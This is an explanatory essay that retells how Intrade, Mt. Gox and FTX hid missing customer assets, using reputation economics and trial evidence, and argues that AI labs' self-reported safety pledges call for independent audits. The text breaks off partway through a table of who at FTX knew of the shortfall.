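# What the collapses of Intrade, Mt. Gox and FTX teach about relying on AI labs' safety pledges

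## What were customers asked to trust, and what do AI labs ask the public to trust?

Intrade, Mt. Gox and FTX were online trading businesses that held their customers' money and failed when some of it was found to be missing. Intrade, an Irish prediction market where people bet against one another on elections and other events, stopped trading and froze withdrawals in March 2013. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that at its height handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt in February 2014 with hundreds of thousands of bitcoins missing. FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. The sentencing judge put its customers' losses at about $8 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). All three were self-policed platforms, meaning that each held customers' assets and was mainly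 responsible for checking that it held them properly.

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They don't look after people's savings, but they do make public promises about safety, such as which dangers they will test a model for and what they will do if they find one. They also mostly check for themselves whether they have kept those promises. Someone who relies on such a promise is much like an FTX customer reading an account balance, because in both cases the statement comes from the party whose conduct it describes.

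### Custody, and how a hole stays hidden

Custody means holding assets that belong to someone else. A cloakroom must give each guest the same coat back, so a missing coat is noticed that evening. But any dollar can replace another, so a platform that has lost or spent one customer's deposit can pay that customer with someone else's.

The standard protection is segregation, which means keeping customers' assets apart from the firm's own, in law and in practice. Legal separation stops the firm's creditors from claiming customers' assets if the firm fails. In practice, the firm keeps those assets in separate accounts and doesn't use them for its own expenses, such as salaries. Mixing customers' assets with the firm's own is called commingling. After FTX collapsed, its new management reported that the company had commingled customer deposits and corporate funds from the start, according to the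 news site The Block.

Intrade shows why keeping customers' money separate matters even when a business looks safe by design. Suppose a contract pays 10 if a candidate wins, and two members agree on a price of 6. The buyer puts up 6 and the seller puts up 4, which is the most each can lose. The exchange pays the 10 to whichever member is right, so it can cover either result as long as it still has the money. In *A Prediction Market Mystery*, the economist Sethi (2013) explained that the exchange must therefore keep the money in cash, insured deposits or something as safe as Treasury bills, and must not spend it on wages or expenses. Intrade's published "Trust and Security Statement" told members that their funds were in segregated accounts at Irish banks, but no mechanism ensured that Intrade kept this promise. The day after Intrade closed, Sethi's best guess was that it had not kept members'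 money separate. Some months earlier, Sethi had worried about Intrade's deposits, but mainly because the Irish banks might collapse, and had discounted the possibility that the exchange itself might divert the money.

A platform's shortfall is what it owes its customers minus what it holds for them. For example, a platform that owes 100 and holds 60 has a shortfall of 40. Suppose its customers withdraw a total of 2 a day and nobody deposits anything, which is the worst case for the platform.

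| Day | Owed to customers | Held for them | Shortfall | Held for each 1 owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.00 |

For thirty days, everyone who asks for money gets all of it on time. If new deposits match withdrawals at 2 a day, the platform can keep paying indefinitely. Trading does not reveal the shortfall either, because when one member wins a bet against another, the platform changes two entries in its books and pays out no cash. A customer who makes a test withdrawal learns only that the platform had that much cash that day.

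The shortfall becomes visible when many customers want their money at once. If they ask for 70 in a single afternoon, the platform runs out after paying 60. The collapse tends to be sudden because each customer who leaves with full payment makes those who stay worse off, as the last column of the table shows, so anyone who suspects a shortfall has good reason to get out first. Customers who learn of it only after the others have left can do little about it.

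### What an AI lab promises

A pledge is an AI lab's public promise about its safety conduct, whether or not any law enforces it. The most detailed pledges are in a lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, a framework might say that the lab will test whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and, if so, will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. The system card, which a lab publishes with a model, reports the lab's tests and safeguards and is roughly its own account of keeping the framework's promises.

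An audit is an independent check of a firm's claims and practices, based on non-public information. Many outsiders test AI models through public products, and their work is valuable, but without non-public information they cannot establish what happened inside the company. A lab's system card includes only the tests that the lab chose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how audits of AI labs should work, lists some of what public information rarely shows: the exact conditions of a test, whether its results carry over to other situations, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

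This leaves the public with evidence from the lab's staff, who can see everything but have an interest in the answer, and from outside testers, who may have no such interest but usually can't see enough. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to discount the staff's view even if nobody is lying. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. And a company racing to release a product also decides whether that product is too risky to release, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early.

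Publishing everything would have drawbacks, because some of the details would help people get around the safeguards and others take an expert to interpret. Banks and manufacturers have secrets too, and in those industries an auditor usually examines the confidential material and publishes a conclusion.

### When a good name is enough

Trusting a business that checks itself is sometimes reasonable. People do it all the time, mostly without harm, and economists have a good explanation of why.

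Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises if no court will enforce them and its managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. They assumed, in the customers' favour, that customers talk to one another freely, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the next period. Even so, a firm will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to cost, because it has no profit on future sales to lose. It stays honest only if it earns a steady margin on repeat business whose discounted future value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this margin to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

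Their customers always find out. Real ones may not, and the incentive to cut quality lies in the gains a seller can take before buyers catch on, as Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, describes it. Putting the two ideas together gives a simple condition. Let G be the gain from misusing the assets, V the value of the firm's future business, and p the chance of being found out in time, while there is still business to lose. Reputation deters misconduct when

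p × V > G

Suppose that the gain from cheating, G, is 10 million and the firm's reputation, V, is worth 50 million. If the chance of discovery, p, is one in two, the firm stands to lose 25 million on average by cheating, which is more than it gains, so its reputation protects the customers. If p is one in twenty, the expected loss is 2.5 million and cheating is profitable, even though the reputation is worth just as much. The expected loss equals the gain at p = 0.2, and cheating is profitable whenever p is lower than that.

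The condition is a simplification, but it agrees with the fuller mathematics in an earlier version of the same work, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Suppose a product costs 10 to make well and 6 to make badly, and the interest rate is 5% per period. If buyers always notice bad quality after one period, the seller needs a margin of only 0.20 to stay honest. If they notice one time in twenty, the seller needs a margin of 4. At that interest rate, a margin of 4 per period forever is worth 80, and a one-in-twenty chance of losing it means an expected loss of 4, exactly what the seller saves by cheating once. Delay also raises the required margin. When interest rates are low, a lag of several periods before buyers notice has much the same effect as multiplying the interest rate by the number of periods.

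Opacity lowers p, the chance that misconduct is detected. A valuable reputation (a large V) is real evidence of honesty where outsiders can easily see a firm's conduct, but weak evidence where they can't, because the firm can then misuse the assets and keep its good name.

FTX is a difficult case for anyone who judges a firm by how much it has to lose. Klein and Leffler argue that heavy advertising should reassure customers, since a firm that has spent a fortune on its name would lose that investment if it were caught cheating. Neumeister recounts that FTX advertised during the Super Bowl and had endorsements from Tom Brady and Stephen Curry while its founder was spending customers' funds on real estate, political contributions and investments. Klein and Leffler's argument assumes that customers will hear about cheating and that the firm is risking its own money. If a firm mixes customers'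 funds with its own, customers may be paying for the advertisements.

V can also change. Klein and Leffler note that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no margin can keep it honest in its last period, because it has no later sales to lose. A platform with a large hidden shortfall is in a similar position. Its future business may be worth little, and admitting the shortfall would force it to close, so it has the least reason to behave well when customers most need it to.

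The best evidence on the size of p comes from companies that are watched much more closely than Intrade or FTX were. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about one fraud in three is detected in normal times, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. The paper uses the fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, and its former clients suddenly faced extra scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and short sellers. The estimate comes from comparing how much earlier misconduct came to light at those companies and at others. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the cases generally settled before a verdict. The estimate is also an upper bound, because even the extra scrutiny will have missed some fraud. If p is one in three, V has to be more than three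 times G before reputation deters misconduct. None of the three platforms was a listed company, so their p was probably no higher.

AI labs have a further problem, which concerns V. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied how British firms' share prices responded when regulators announced penalties against them between 2001 and early 2011. The effect of these announcements was unusually easy to isolate because the regulators said nothing in public until they had finished a case and set the penalty. On average, the firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt people who did no business with the firm, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

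A stolen deposit hurts a customer, but many of the labs' pledges concern harm to people who may never have used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. If the British pattern holds for AI, which nobody has shown, a lab that broke such a pledge might lose little business even after being caught. Some customers, particularly governments and large companies, may care more than the pattern suggests because they would not want to be linked to a disaster. Still, V in the condition is the business a lab would lose over the specific pledge it broke, which could be far less than the whole value of the company. For a lab, G is mostly the time and money it saves by skipping a test, or the weeks it gains on a competitor.

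The day after Intrade closed, Sethi drew this lesson: "Reputational effects alone are simply not enough." Outsiders can do little to change the value of a firm's reputation. They can sometimes reduce G by putting customers' assets out of the firm's reach, as real segregation does. Mostly, they can make misconduct easier to detect, which raises p. Which measures would have raised p at Intrade, Mt. Gox and FTX while there was still money to save, and would any of them work on an AI lab, where there is no account balance to check?

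## How did Intrade and Mt. Gox keep running with customers' assets missing?

When they closed, Intrade was short about $700,000 and Mt. Gox was short several hundred thousand bitcoins. Intrade had made large payments to its chief executive that nobody could later explain, while hackers took most of Mt. Gox's coins. Both businesses kept paying withdrawals for roughly two years or more after the trouble began, and for most of that time outsiders could read almost nothing that would have revealed it.

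### Intrade

Intrade had little risk of losing money on its contracts, because the buyer and seller together put up the full payout when they traded. It never had to ask them for more money later. Futures exchanges often do, because they usually take only a fraction of the possible loss as a deposit, and a trader may be unable to pay more when the price moves against them. As Sethi pointed out, each Intrade trader was in effect betting against the exchange, but the exchange's positions cancelled out exactly, so it didn't matter to Intrade who won an election. Unless a bank failed, money could go missing only if somebody took it out of the accounts.

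John Delaney, who ran Intrade, died on Everest in May 2011. *More On InTrade Shutdown* (Blackman, 2013) quotes a *Financial Times* report that auditors had found $2.6 million of insufficiently documented payments to Delaney in 2010 and 2011. According to The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million*, Intrade paid Delaney €1.07 million, and its parent company paid him another €612,283 and an unnamed third party €265,483. Those add up to about €1.95 million, or roughly $2.5 million at early 2013 exchange rates, so the $2.6 million probably includes the payment to the third party.

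Both companies recorded the payments in their accounts as debts due to be repaid, which can hide a shortfall. If a firm pays out a million and records it as a loan, it has a million less in the bank, but its total assets on paper don't change. The firm can't use that loan to pay a customer who wants to withdraw this week, and Intrade's main borrower was dead.

On 26 November 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and options in the United States, sued Intrade and its parent for letting Americans trade illegal options, in defiance of a 2005 order, and for filing false forms. The suit did not concern the missing money, but it damaged Intrade's business. Intrade told its American customers the same day to start closing their accounts, according to Fox Business' *Intrade Tells U.S. Customers to Empty Accounts After CFTC Suit*. It wanted their money out by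 the end of the year. Americans made up an estimated 40% of its users. Intrade recorded 52,166 trades from 1 January to early March 2013, compared with a million in all of 2012, so the daily pace fell to little more than a quarter of the 2012 average.

Withdrawals on that scale would have reduced the money Intrade held but not the amount missing. No published figure shows how much the Americans withdrew, so it is only a reasonable guess that their withdrawals brought on the crisis.

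In February 2013 Intrade filed its 2011 accounts with the Irish companies registration office. The auditors' report mentioned "significant financial irregularities" and the payments to Delaney. On 10 March the exchange stopped trading, settled every open contract at the current price and froze its bank accounts. It told members that the circumstances "may include financial irregularities" and that Irish law obliged the directors to act.

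Ronald Bernstein, a director since November, wrote to customers on 5 April. CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013) reports that he told them Intrade was $700,000 short, would probably go into liquidation unless it could fix this quickly, and wanted "forbearance" from anyone with more than $1,000 in an account. Forbearance meant that customers would take half their money immediately and accept a "solemn promise" about the rest, The Irish Times reported. They had until 16 April to agree. Bernstein also planned to pursue two unnamed parties for more than $3.5 million.

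The customers who agreed did better than they had reason to expect. *Updates from Intrade* (Blackman, 2013) reproduces a press release from November 2013 in which Intrade announced that it would restore all of the forbearance money by the 18th of that month. If it did, those customers lost only the use of their money for about eight months. The CFTC's case ran until 2018 and ended in a $3 million penalty. The CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018) adds that the companies gave up almost $250,000, which went to American customers, but this was over the illegal options, not the missing cash.

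In November 2012, a careful customer could have known that Intrade was accused of ignoring a regulator's order for years. That was a bad sign about the company, but it didn't show whether customers' money was in its bank accounts. The only public document that bore on custody was the February filing, which covered a year that had ended some fourteen months earlier. When it was filed, Delaney had been dead for 21 months. The auditors did find the payments, but so late that a customer who read their remarks in the filing would have had only a few weeks to withdraw. The *Financial Times* story that brought their findings to a wide readership came out after the accounts were frozen.

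### Mt. Gox's losses in 2011

Bitcoins are entries in a public ledger, the blockchain, which anyone can use to work out how many coins each address holds. Anyone who has an address's private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins there, and a copy of the key works as well as the original. An exchange keeps some keys in a hot wallet, on a server connected to the internet, so that it can pay withdrawals automatically. The rest should be kept offline, in cold storage, which at Mt. Gox meant printed sheets of paper.

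Jed McCaleb, an American programmer, turned a disused website for trading game cards into the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox in July 2010. In February 2011 he agreed to sell it to Mark Karpelès, a French programmer living in Tokyo, for no money up front and a share of later revenue. On 1 March, during the handover, hackers copied the hot wallet's key file and took 80,000 bitcoins, about a third of all customer deposits (WizSec, *The 80,000 stolen MtGox bitcoins*, 2020). The exchange kept paying withdrawals out of new deposits.

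The two men knew about this theft within days and did not tell customers. McCaleb understood that a shortfall can persist as long as customers don't withdraw too much. In an April 2011 email, published by Adelstein and Stucky in *Who Pulled Off the Biggest Bitcoin Heist in History?*, he reasoned that customers' total balance would probably never fall below 80,000 coins, so "maybe you don't really need to worry about it."

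Replacing the missing coins would also have been cheap at that point. In early April the 80,000 coins were worth about $62,400, and McCaleb had written in January that an investment group wanted to put roughly $150,000 into the business. Buying that many coins at once would have been hard even then, because there weren't enough for sale on Mt. Gox, and by 2 June they were worth over $800,000. Karpelès had signed a nondisclosure agreement with McCaleb and, according to Adelstein and Stucky, could not discuss the loss with anyone who might have helped.

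Most of what the public knows about the later losses comes from Kim Nilsson, a Swedish software engineer with 12.7 bitcoins stuck at Mt. Gox. Nilsson and some other customers founded WizSec, a small security firm, to investigate the collapse. The firm soon dissolved, but Nilsson kept investigating unpaid for years. The table follows the list in a talk by Nilsson (2018).

| When | What happened | Bitcoins lost |
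| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2011 | Hackers copied the hot wallet | 80,000 |
| May 2011 | A thief took 300,000 coins from an unsecured network drive, then returned them for a 1% fee | 3,000 |
| June 2011 | A hacker used McCaleb's administrator account to alter balances and crash the market | 2,000 |
| August 2011 | Mt. Gox took on the debts of Bitomat, an exchange that had deleted its own keys | 17,000 |
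| September 2011 | A hacker inflated balances in the database and withdrew the money | 77,500 |
| September 2011 to mid-2013 | A thief copied the hot wallet again and drained it | 630,000 |
| From October 2011 | Mt. Gox's software mistook some of the thief's transfers for customer deposits | 30,000 |
| October 2011 | A software bug sent coins to an address from which nobody can spend | 2,609 |
| 2011 to 2013 | An in-house trading programme lost money | 22,800 |

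The total is about 865,000. Even without the long drain of the hot wallet, Mt. Gox would have been deeply insolvent by the autumn of 2011.

### A transfer of 424,242 bitcoins

The hack of June 2011 was obvious to customers because the price on Mt. Gox collapsed. Afterwards Karpelès moved 424,242.42424242 bitcoins in a single transfer to show that the exchange still had its coins (Nilsson, 2015, *The missing MtGox bitcoins*). The amount was unusual enough for anyone to find the transfer on the public ledger.

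As evidence of control it was good, since nobody could have moved those coins without the keys. But it gave no information about the other side of the balance sheet. By Nilsson's later count Mt. Gox was already about 85,000 coins short. An exchange that owed 510,000 and held 425,000 could have made exactly the same transfer as one that owed 400,000 and was perfectly sound. (Cryptographic proofs of reserves, which came later, try to deal with this by covering customers' balances too.)

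The evidence from the transfer also went out of date quickly. Within about four months a thief was emptying the hot wallet, but people looking for reassurance could still see the old transaction on the ledger.

### The long drain

In September 2011 somebody copied the hot wallet's key file a second time. The file wasn't encrypted, because the standard bitcoin software didn't add encryption until later that month. According to WizSec's *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017), the copy held the keys to the coins already in the wallet and to addresses where customers would keep sending deposits. Michael Gronager, whose firm Chainalysis investigated for the bankruptcy trustee, told Wieczner (2018), in *Mt. Gox and the Surprising Redemption of Bitcoin’s Biggest Villain*, that nine times out of ten the thief took coins as soon as they came in.

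The file contained up to 100,000 keys. Mt. Gox kept generating new ones, eventually about 4 million, so the thief controlled a shrinking share of the addresses and was stealing very little by mid-2013.

Mt. Gox's own software made things worse. A bitcoin payment often leaves change, as paying with a banknote does, and the wallet sends it to a fresh address of its own. The thief's copy of the wallet drew on the same stock of 100 fresh addresses as the original, and Mt. Gox had meanwhile given some of them to customers for deposits. When the thief's change arrived at those addresses, the exchange recorded it as new deposits and credited the customers. In this way, 48 customers received 44,300 bitcoins, and they quickly withdrew most of it instead of reporting the mistake.

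Nilsson suggests that several hundred thousand coins may have left unnoticed because staff kept refilling the hot wallet the thief was draining. Surplus coins flowed automatically from the hot wallet to the paper wallets, and when the hot wallet ran low, somebody scanned a paper wallet to top it up. If nobody compared the amounts going each way, the steady theft would have looked like ordinary withdrawals. Karpelès gave Wieczner a similar explanation, saying that the coins didn't exactly decrease, "they didn't increase as much as they should." That is believable for a business growing as fast as Mt. Gox.

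Mt. Gox's failure to count its bitcoin is much harder to excuse. The man in charge of the accounts told Adelstein and Stucky that he had urged Karpelès several times to reconcile the bitcoin and cash balances. Karpelès called it *mendokusai*, a pain, and said it would mean bringing offline coins online, where hackers could reach them. But the bitcoin ledger is public, so anyone with a list of the exchange's addresses could have added up its bitcoin balances without using the private keys.

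Nilsson eventually did this from outside. He matched a leaked log of deposits and withdrawals to transactions on the blockchain and built a list of more than 2 million Mt. Gox addresses. He could then compare what the exchange should have held with what it did hold. The gap was small in August 2011 but had reached several hundred thousand coins by the end of that year. By the middle of 2013, Mt. Gox had practically no spendable bitcoins left. CoinDesk's *Most Mt Gox Bitcoins Were Gone by May 2013, Report Claims* puts the holdings at 100,000 or fewer from May onwards.

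Leaked data and anonymous insiders are not ideal sources, but the matching rules out large-scale fake deposits because the coins did arrive. Wieczner also reports that several experts have confirmed the timing from the blockchain. Mt. Gox closed in February 2014, so it had been running on customers' incoming deposits for about eight months.

### 2013: a true excuse and a trusted friend

Mt. Gox customers had trouble withdrawing dollars in 2013. The exchange suspended dollar withdrawals in June and announced in July that they had resumed, but few had gone through by September.

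Mt. Gox's slow withdrawals in 2013 had an innocent explanation that was true. American authorities seized $5 million from the company that year. *Recording Shows Mizuho Pushed to End Dealings With Mt. Gox* (Mochizuki, Fukase and Chu, 2014) reported from a taped conversation that Mizuho Bank, which handled the exchange's transfers, wanted to stop doing business with it. Karpelès said that Mizuho later refused to send money abroad at all, leaving the exchange with a postal bank that would make at most ten transfers a day. In August 2013, Cawrey (2013) asked in the headline of *Withdrawals from Mt. Gox* whether the cause was growing pains or a banking bottleneck. The exchange did have both problems, but they were unrelated to the missing bitcoins.

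Roger Ver, an early bitcoin investor, had helped Karpelès get the site running again after the June 2011 hack. In July 2013 Ver recorded a video at the company's Tokyo office. He said that Karpelès had shown him bank statements and letters, and that he was sure the banks were causing the delays, not a lack of liquidity at Mt. Gox. Ver apologised after the collapse.

Nothing suggests that Ver was lying, and the bank statements may well have been genuine. But a bank statement shows only how many dollars an exchange has, not how many bitcoins it has or how much of either currency it owes. Ver saw what the chief executive chose to show him and passed on a conclusion about the whole business, and viewers who trusted Ver couldn't tell how little he had been able to check.

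That same month Teikoku Databank, Japan's largest credit-rating agency, gave Mt. Gox a D4, the worst grade on its scale. Adelstein and Stucky concede that the agency may not have known how to value bitcoins. But one of its reasons, that Mt. Gox lacked qualified accounting staff, was correct.

### Willy

Mt. Gox was also trading against its own customers. McCaleb had suggested something like this in the April 2011 email. He proposed that Karpelès buy bitcoins on the exchange, which he described as "really just moving the BTC debt to the USD side".

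Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100 bitcoins and holds 60. It creates an account, credits it with $4,000 that nobody deposited, and uses that balance to buy 40 bitcoins from customers at $100 each. The exchange now owes customers only the 60 bitcoins it holds, but it also owes the sellers $4,000 that it doesn't have. It gains from the trade only if the price of bitcoin later rises.

After the collapse, customers studying leaked trading records found a series of accounts that behaved this way and nicknamed the operator Willy. WizSec's *MtGox investigation update and preliminary release* (2015) reconstructs the pattern. From 27 September 2013, one account at a time bought 10 to 20 bitcoins every few minutes until it had spent a set sum, such as $2.5 million, and then another took over. The accounts seemed able to trade even when nobody else could reach the site. By the end of November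 they had bought more than 250,000 bitcoins, which very probably pushed up the price for everybody else. Around 28 January 2014, the programme apparently switched to selling.

Most of the coins had disappeared before this buying spree began, so Willy wasn't the main cause, as some people had suspected it was. But the trading, which was meant to make up the shortfall, made it larger. Nilsson traces the practice back to 2011 and calculates that it cost Mt. Gox $51.6 million as well as the 22,800 bitcoins in the table.

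### The collapse and the trial

Mt. Gox stopped bitcoin withdrawals on 7 February 2014 and three days later blamed a software flaw. On 24 February a blogger published a leaked crisis plan, and the exchange shut down the next day. It then filed for bankruptcy and declared about 850,000 bitcoins missing. About 750,000 belonged to customers and 100,000 to the company. The missing bitcoins were worth about $473 million and made up 7% of all bitcoins in existence.

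On 7 March, Karpelès was going through old wallets at home when he found 200,000 bitcoins in an archived file untouched for three years, which left about 650,000 missing. These totals are approximate. Adelstein and Stucky warn that the accounting was so poor that even a precise-looking company figure of 744,408 was unreliable.

By May 2017, the coins recovered from a forgotten file were worth more than all the claims. Japanese bankruptcy law had fixed the claims at the 2014 price of $483 per coin, and the price of bitcoin had risen far above that.

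Japanese police arrested Karpelès in August 2015. At his trial he admitted running Willy, which he called the "obligation exchange", but denied that it was illegal. In March 2019 the Tokyo District Court convicted him of tampering with electronic records and gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years. The court found that he had falsified records by mixing his own money with the exchange's, according to Modern Consensus' *Mt. Gox CEO acquitted on most serious charges*. It acquitted him of embezzlement, for which it saw "no criminal evidence", according to BloombergQuint's *Former Mt. Gox CEO Mark Karpeles Gets Suspended Jail Term*. The verdict did not address the largest question, the disappearance of the bitcoins, because Karpelès was not on trial for it, as Bloomberg's *Former Mt. Gox CEO Mark Karpeles Gets Suspended Jail Term* (2019) notes. He was also not charged with lying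 about insolvency, which even his sympathisers hold against him, according to Wieczner.

### Theft, neglect and secrecy

Most of Mt. Gox's missing coins were stolen, and bad bookkeeping let the theft continue for a long time. Secrecy may have caused much of the bad bookkeeping. Nilsson argues that Mt. Gox couldn't have proper auditing and monitoring because it needed to hide its early losses. A proper count in the summer of 2011 would have shown that tens of thousands of coins were missing, so Karpelès had a reason not to let anyone count, and the much larger theft that autumn went unnoticed. The argument is persuasive, but it is hard to tell whether Karpelès was hiding losses or was an overworked programmer who found accounts tedious, and both could easily be true.

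The main dispute is over when Karpelès learned how much was missing. He says he discovered in February 2014 that the coins were gone. Gronager points out that Willy began buying more heavily at about the time they ran out, and takes this as a reaction to finding the wallet empty. The timing is suggestive, but Karpelès had known since March 2011 that Mt. Gox was 80,000 bitcoins short. At the prices of late 2013, that alone was a frightening sum, so the heavy buying shows that he knew of a shortfall, but not that he knew its size. Gronager doubts that Karpelès was hiding the 200,000 coins, because Karpelès would have used them to keep the exchange running.

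The thief's identity is also unsettled. In July 2017 Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian whose wallets had received most of the stolen coins, but WizSec thinks the evidence against him points to laundering, not theft. American prosecutors later accused two other Russians, Alexey Bilyuchenko and Aleksandr Verner, of belonging to the group that broke in. According to FullyCrypto, they too are charged only with laundering.

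It is still unclear whether Intrade's payments to Delaney were theft, undocumented loans or pay that nobody recorded properly. Bernstein said in April 2013 that he was "very confident" about the causes but could not yet disclose them for legal reasons. Kehoe (2026), in *What they were doing then is exactly — and I mean exactly*, still writes that almost $3 million went to accounts under Delaney's control "without explanation".

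## How did FTX hide its shortfall from customers, investors and auditors?

Investigators know far more about FTX's missing money than about Intrade's or Mt. Gox's, because three of founder Sam Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research, which spent money that customers had deposited with FTX. FTX recorded Alameda's debt in an internal database that customers and investors never saw.

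Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 and FTX in 2019. By 2022 FTX's customers were trading $10–15 billion a day, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and also its main market maker, which meant it constantly offered to buy and sell so that others could trade without waiting. That gave FTX an ordinary business reason to treat Alameda differently from other customers.

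### Customers' dollars in Alameda's bank accounts

At first FTX had no bank account of its own, so it told customers to wire their dollars to Alameda. Later, many deposits went to North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary. FTX misled banks about the purpose of these accounts, according to the second 2023 report by John Ray, the restructuring specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive (summarised in Huang and Pettigrove, 2023). CoinGeek reports that a senior lawyer told an employee to copy answers from Alameda's bank application into North Dimension's. The bank would have seen an application from a trading firm rather than from an exchange that needed somewhere to keep its customers' money.

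An internal FTX account labelled fiat@ftx.com tracked the deposits of fiat (government-issued money, such as dollars). If a customer wired $1,000, the software added $1,000 to the customer's balance and $1,000 to what Alameda owed. The customer's screen correctly showed how much FTX owed them, but it did not show that the cash was in another company's account.

Even insiders struggled to work out how much Alameda owed. A programming error had inflated the fiat@ftx.com figure by billions of dollars. When engineers corrected it in mid-2022, a real debt of about $8 billion remained, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Adam Yedidia — Direct/Cross/Redirect (Part 2)*. Yedidia, a developer and old friend of Bankman-Fried, asked him whether things were all right. Bankman-Fried replied that FTX had been "bulletproof" the year before but no longer was.

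### A balance that could go below zero

Alameda could also take cryptocurrency straight from the exchange. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code. One was a setting called "allow_negative", which let Alameda's balance fall below zero. The setting came with a $65 billion credit line, several times what FTX owed all its customers, so in practice Alameda could withdraw as much as it liked.

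Suppose customers have deposited 100 coins, and Alameda withdraws 60 without having deposited any. FTX's database now shows 100 for the customers and minus 60 for Alameda. The total of 40 matches what remains in the wallets, so the books balance. But the customers can get all their coins back only if Alameda returns the 60. Intrade similarly recorded its payments to Delaney as loans.

Another change to the code exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation. Many FTX customers traded with borrowed money, and the exchange had to keep their losses from falling on others. A trader might put up 100, borrow 400 and buy 500 worth of bitcoin. If the price then fell by 15%, the bitcoin would be worth 425 and the trader's own stake would be down to 25. FTX's software would sell the position around then, before the stake ran out. Executives promoted this system to American politicians as a safety feature,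 but it did not protect customers from Alameda, their largest borrower. According to CryptoPotato's account of Ray's first report, Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, changed the code to permit unlimited withdrawals and added a further exemption for Alameda a week later.

The defence argued at trial that these features had legitimate uses. A market maker places thousands of orders at once and may need credit to do so, and a faulty liquidation of the main market maker could have disrupted the whole exchange. Those reasons could justify credit for trading on FTX, where the assets stay on the exchange, but they don't justify letting Alameda withdraw the assets. Wang testified that Alameda had withdrawn billions for purposes other than market making.

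### Where the money went

Peter Easton, an accounting professor who testified for the prosecution, compared FTX's database with its bank statements and the blockchain. In June 2022 the exchange owed its customers $11.3 billion in ordinary money, but the bank accounts held $2.3 billion. *FTX Failure*, Easton's set of slides built on the trial exhibits, shows what happened to the missing $9 billion.

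| Use of the $11.3 billion | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Investments in companies and funds | 3.85 |
| Transfers to brokerage accounts | 0.97 |
| Paper Bird, a company of Bankman-Fried's | 0.41 |
| Expenses | 0.31 |
| Property | 0.23 |
| Payments to insiders | 0.20 |
| A lobbying group and the FTX Foundation | 0.04 |
| Other | 3.1 |
| Still in the bank | 2.3 |

(The entries add up to slightly more than 11.3 because of rounding.) The investments included $500 million in the AI lab Anthropic and $50 million in Modulo Capital, a trading firm. On 27 June, Alameda sent Modulo one dollar, apparently to test the connection. Ten minutes later, $50 million arrived in the Alameda account, and 31 seconds after that, Alameda sent Modulo the remaining $49,999,999. Easton traces the money to customers.

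Tracing of this kind has limits, because dollars from different sources can't be told apart once they are in a shared account. An accountant has to choose a rule, such as treating the latest dollars to arrive as the first to leave, and a different rule can give a different answer. The defence pressed an FBI accountant on this point over political donations, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Paige Owens — Direct/Cross/Redirect*. The choice of rule doesn't affect the size of the shortfall, which is the same wherever the money went.

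The spending also began while cryptocurrency was still booming. In July 2021, FTX paid $2.2 billion to buy back its own shares from a rival exchange, Binance, and Easton attributes at least $1 billion of that to customers' funds. When prices crashed in 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back. Between May and November, Alameda repaid about $6.6 billion, of which $4.5 billion came from FTX's customers. This let the lenders get out with little trouble, while the customers became Alameda's creditors without knowing it.

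### How big was the hole, and who knew?

Ray's team put the shortfall on the day of the bankruptcy at $8.7 billion. Unchained reports that more than $6.4 billion of that was ordinary money and stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, gave a larger figure in court, $14 billion, but that was everything Alameda had taken over the years, including money it returned. Easton compared customers' balances with the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets and found that on 1 November 2022 the wallets held about a tenth of the $11.2 billion owed, a gap of $10.1 billion.

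Knowledge of the problem spread slowly through the company, mostly in its last six months.

| Who | What they knew | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gary Wang, co-founder | Alameda's balance could go below zero | 2019 |
| Adam Yedidia, developer | Alameda owed about $8 billion | Mid-2022 |
| Caroline Ellison, head of Alameda | Alameda needed customers' money to repay its lenders | Mid-2022 |
| Nishad Singh, head of engineering | Alameda owed $13 billion, much of it customers' money | September 2022 |
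| Can Sun, general counsel | FTX was $7 billion short of what it needed for withdrawals | 7 November 2022 |

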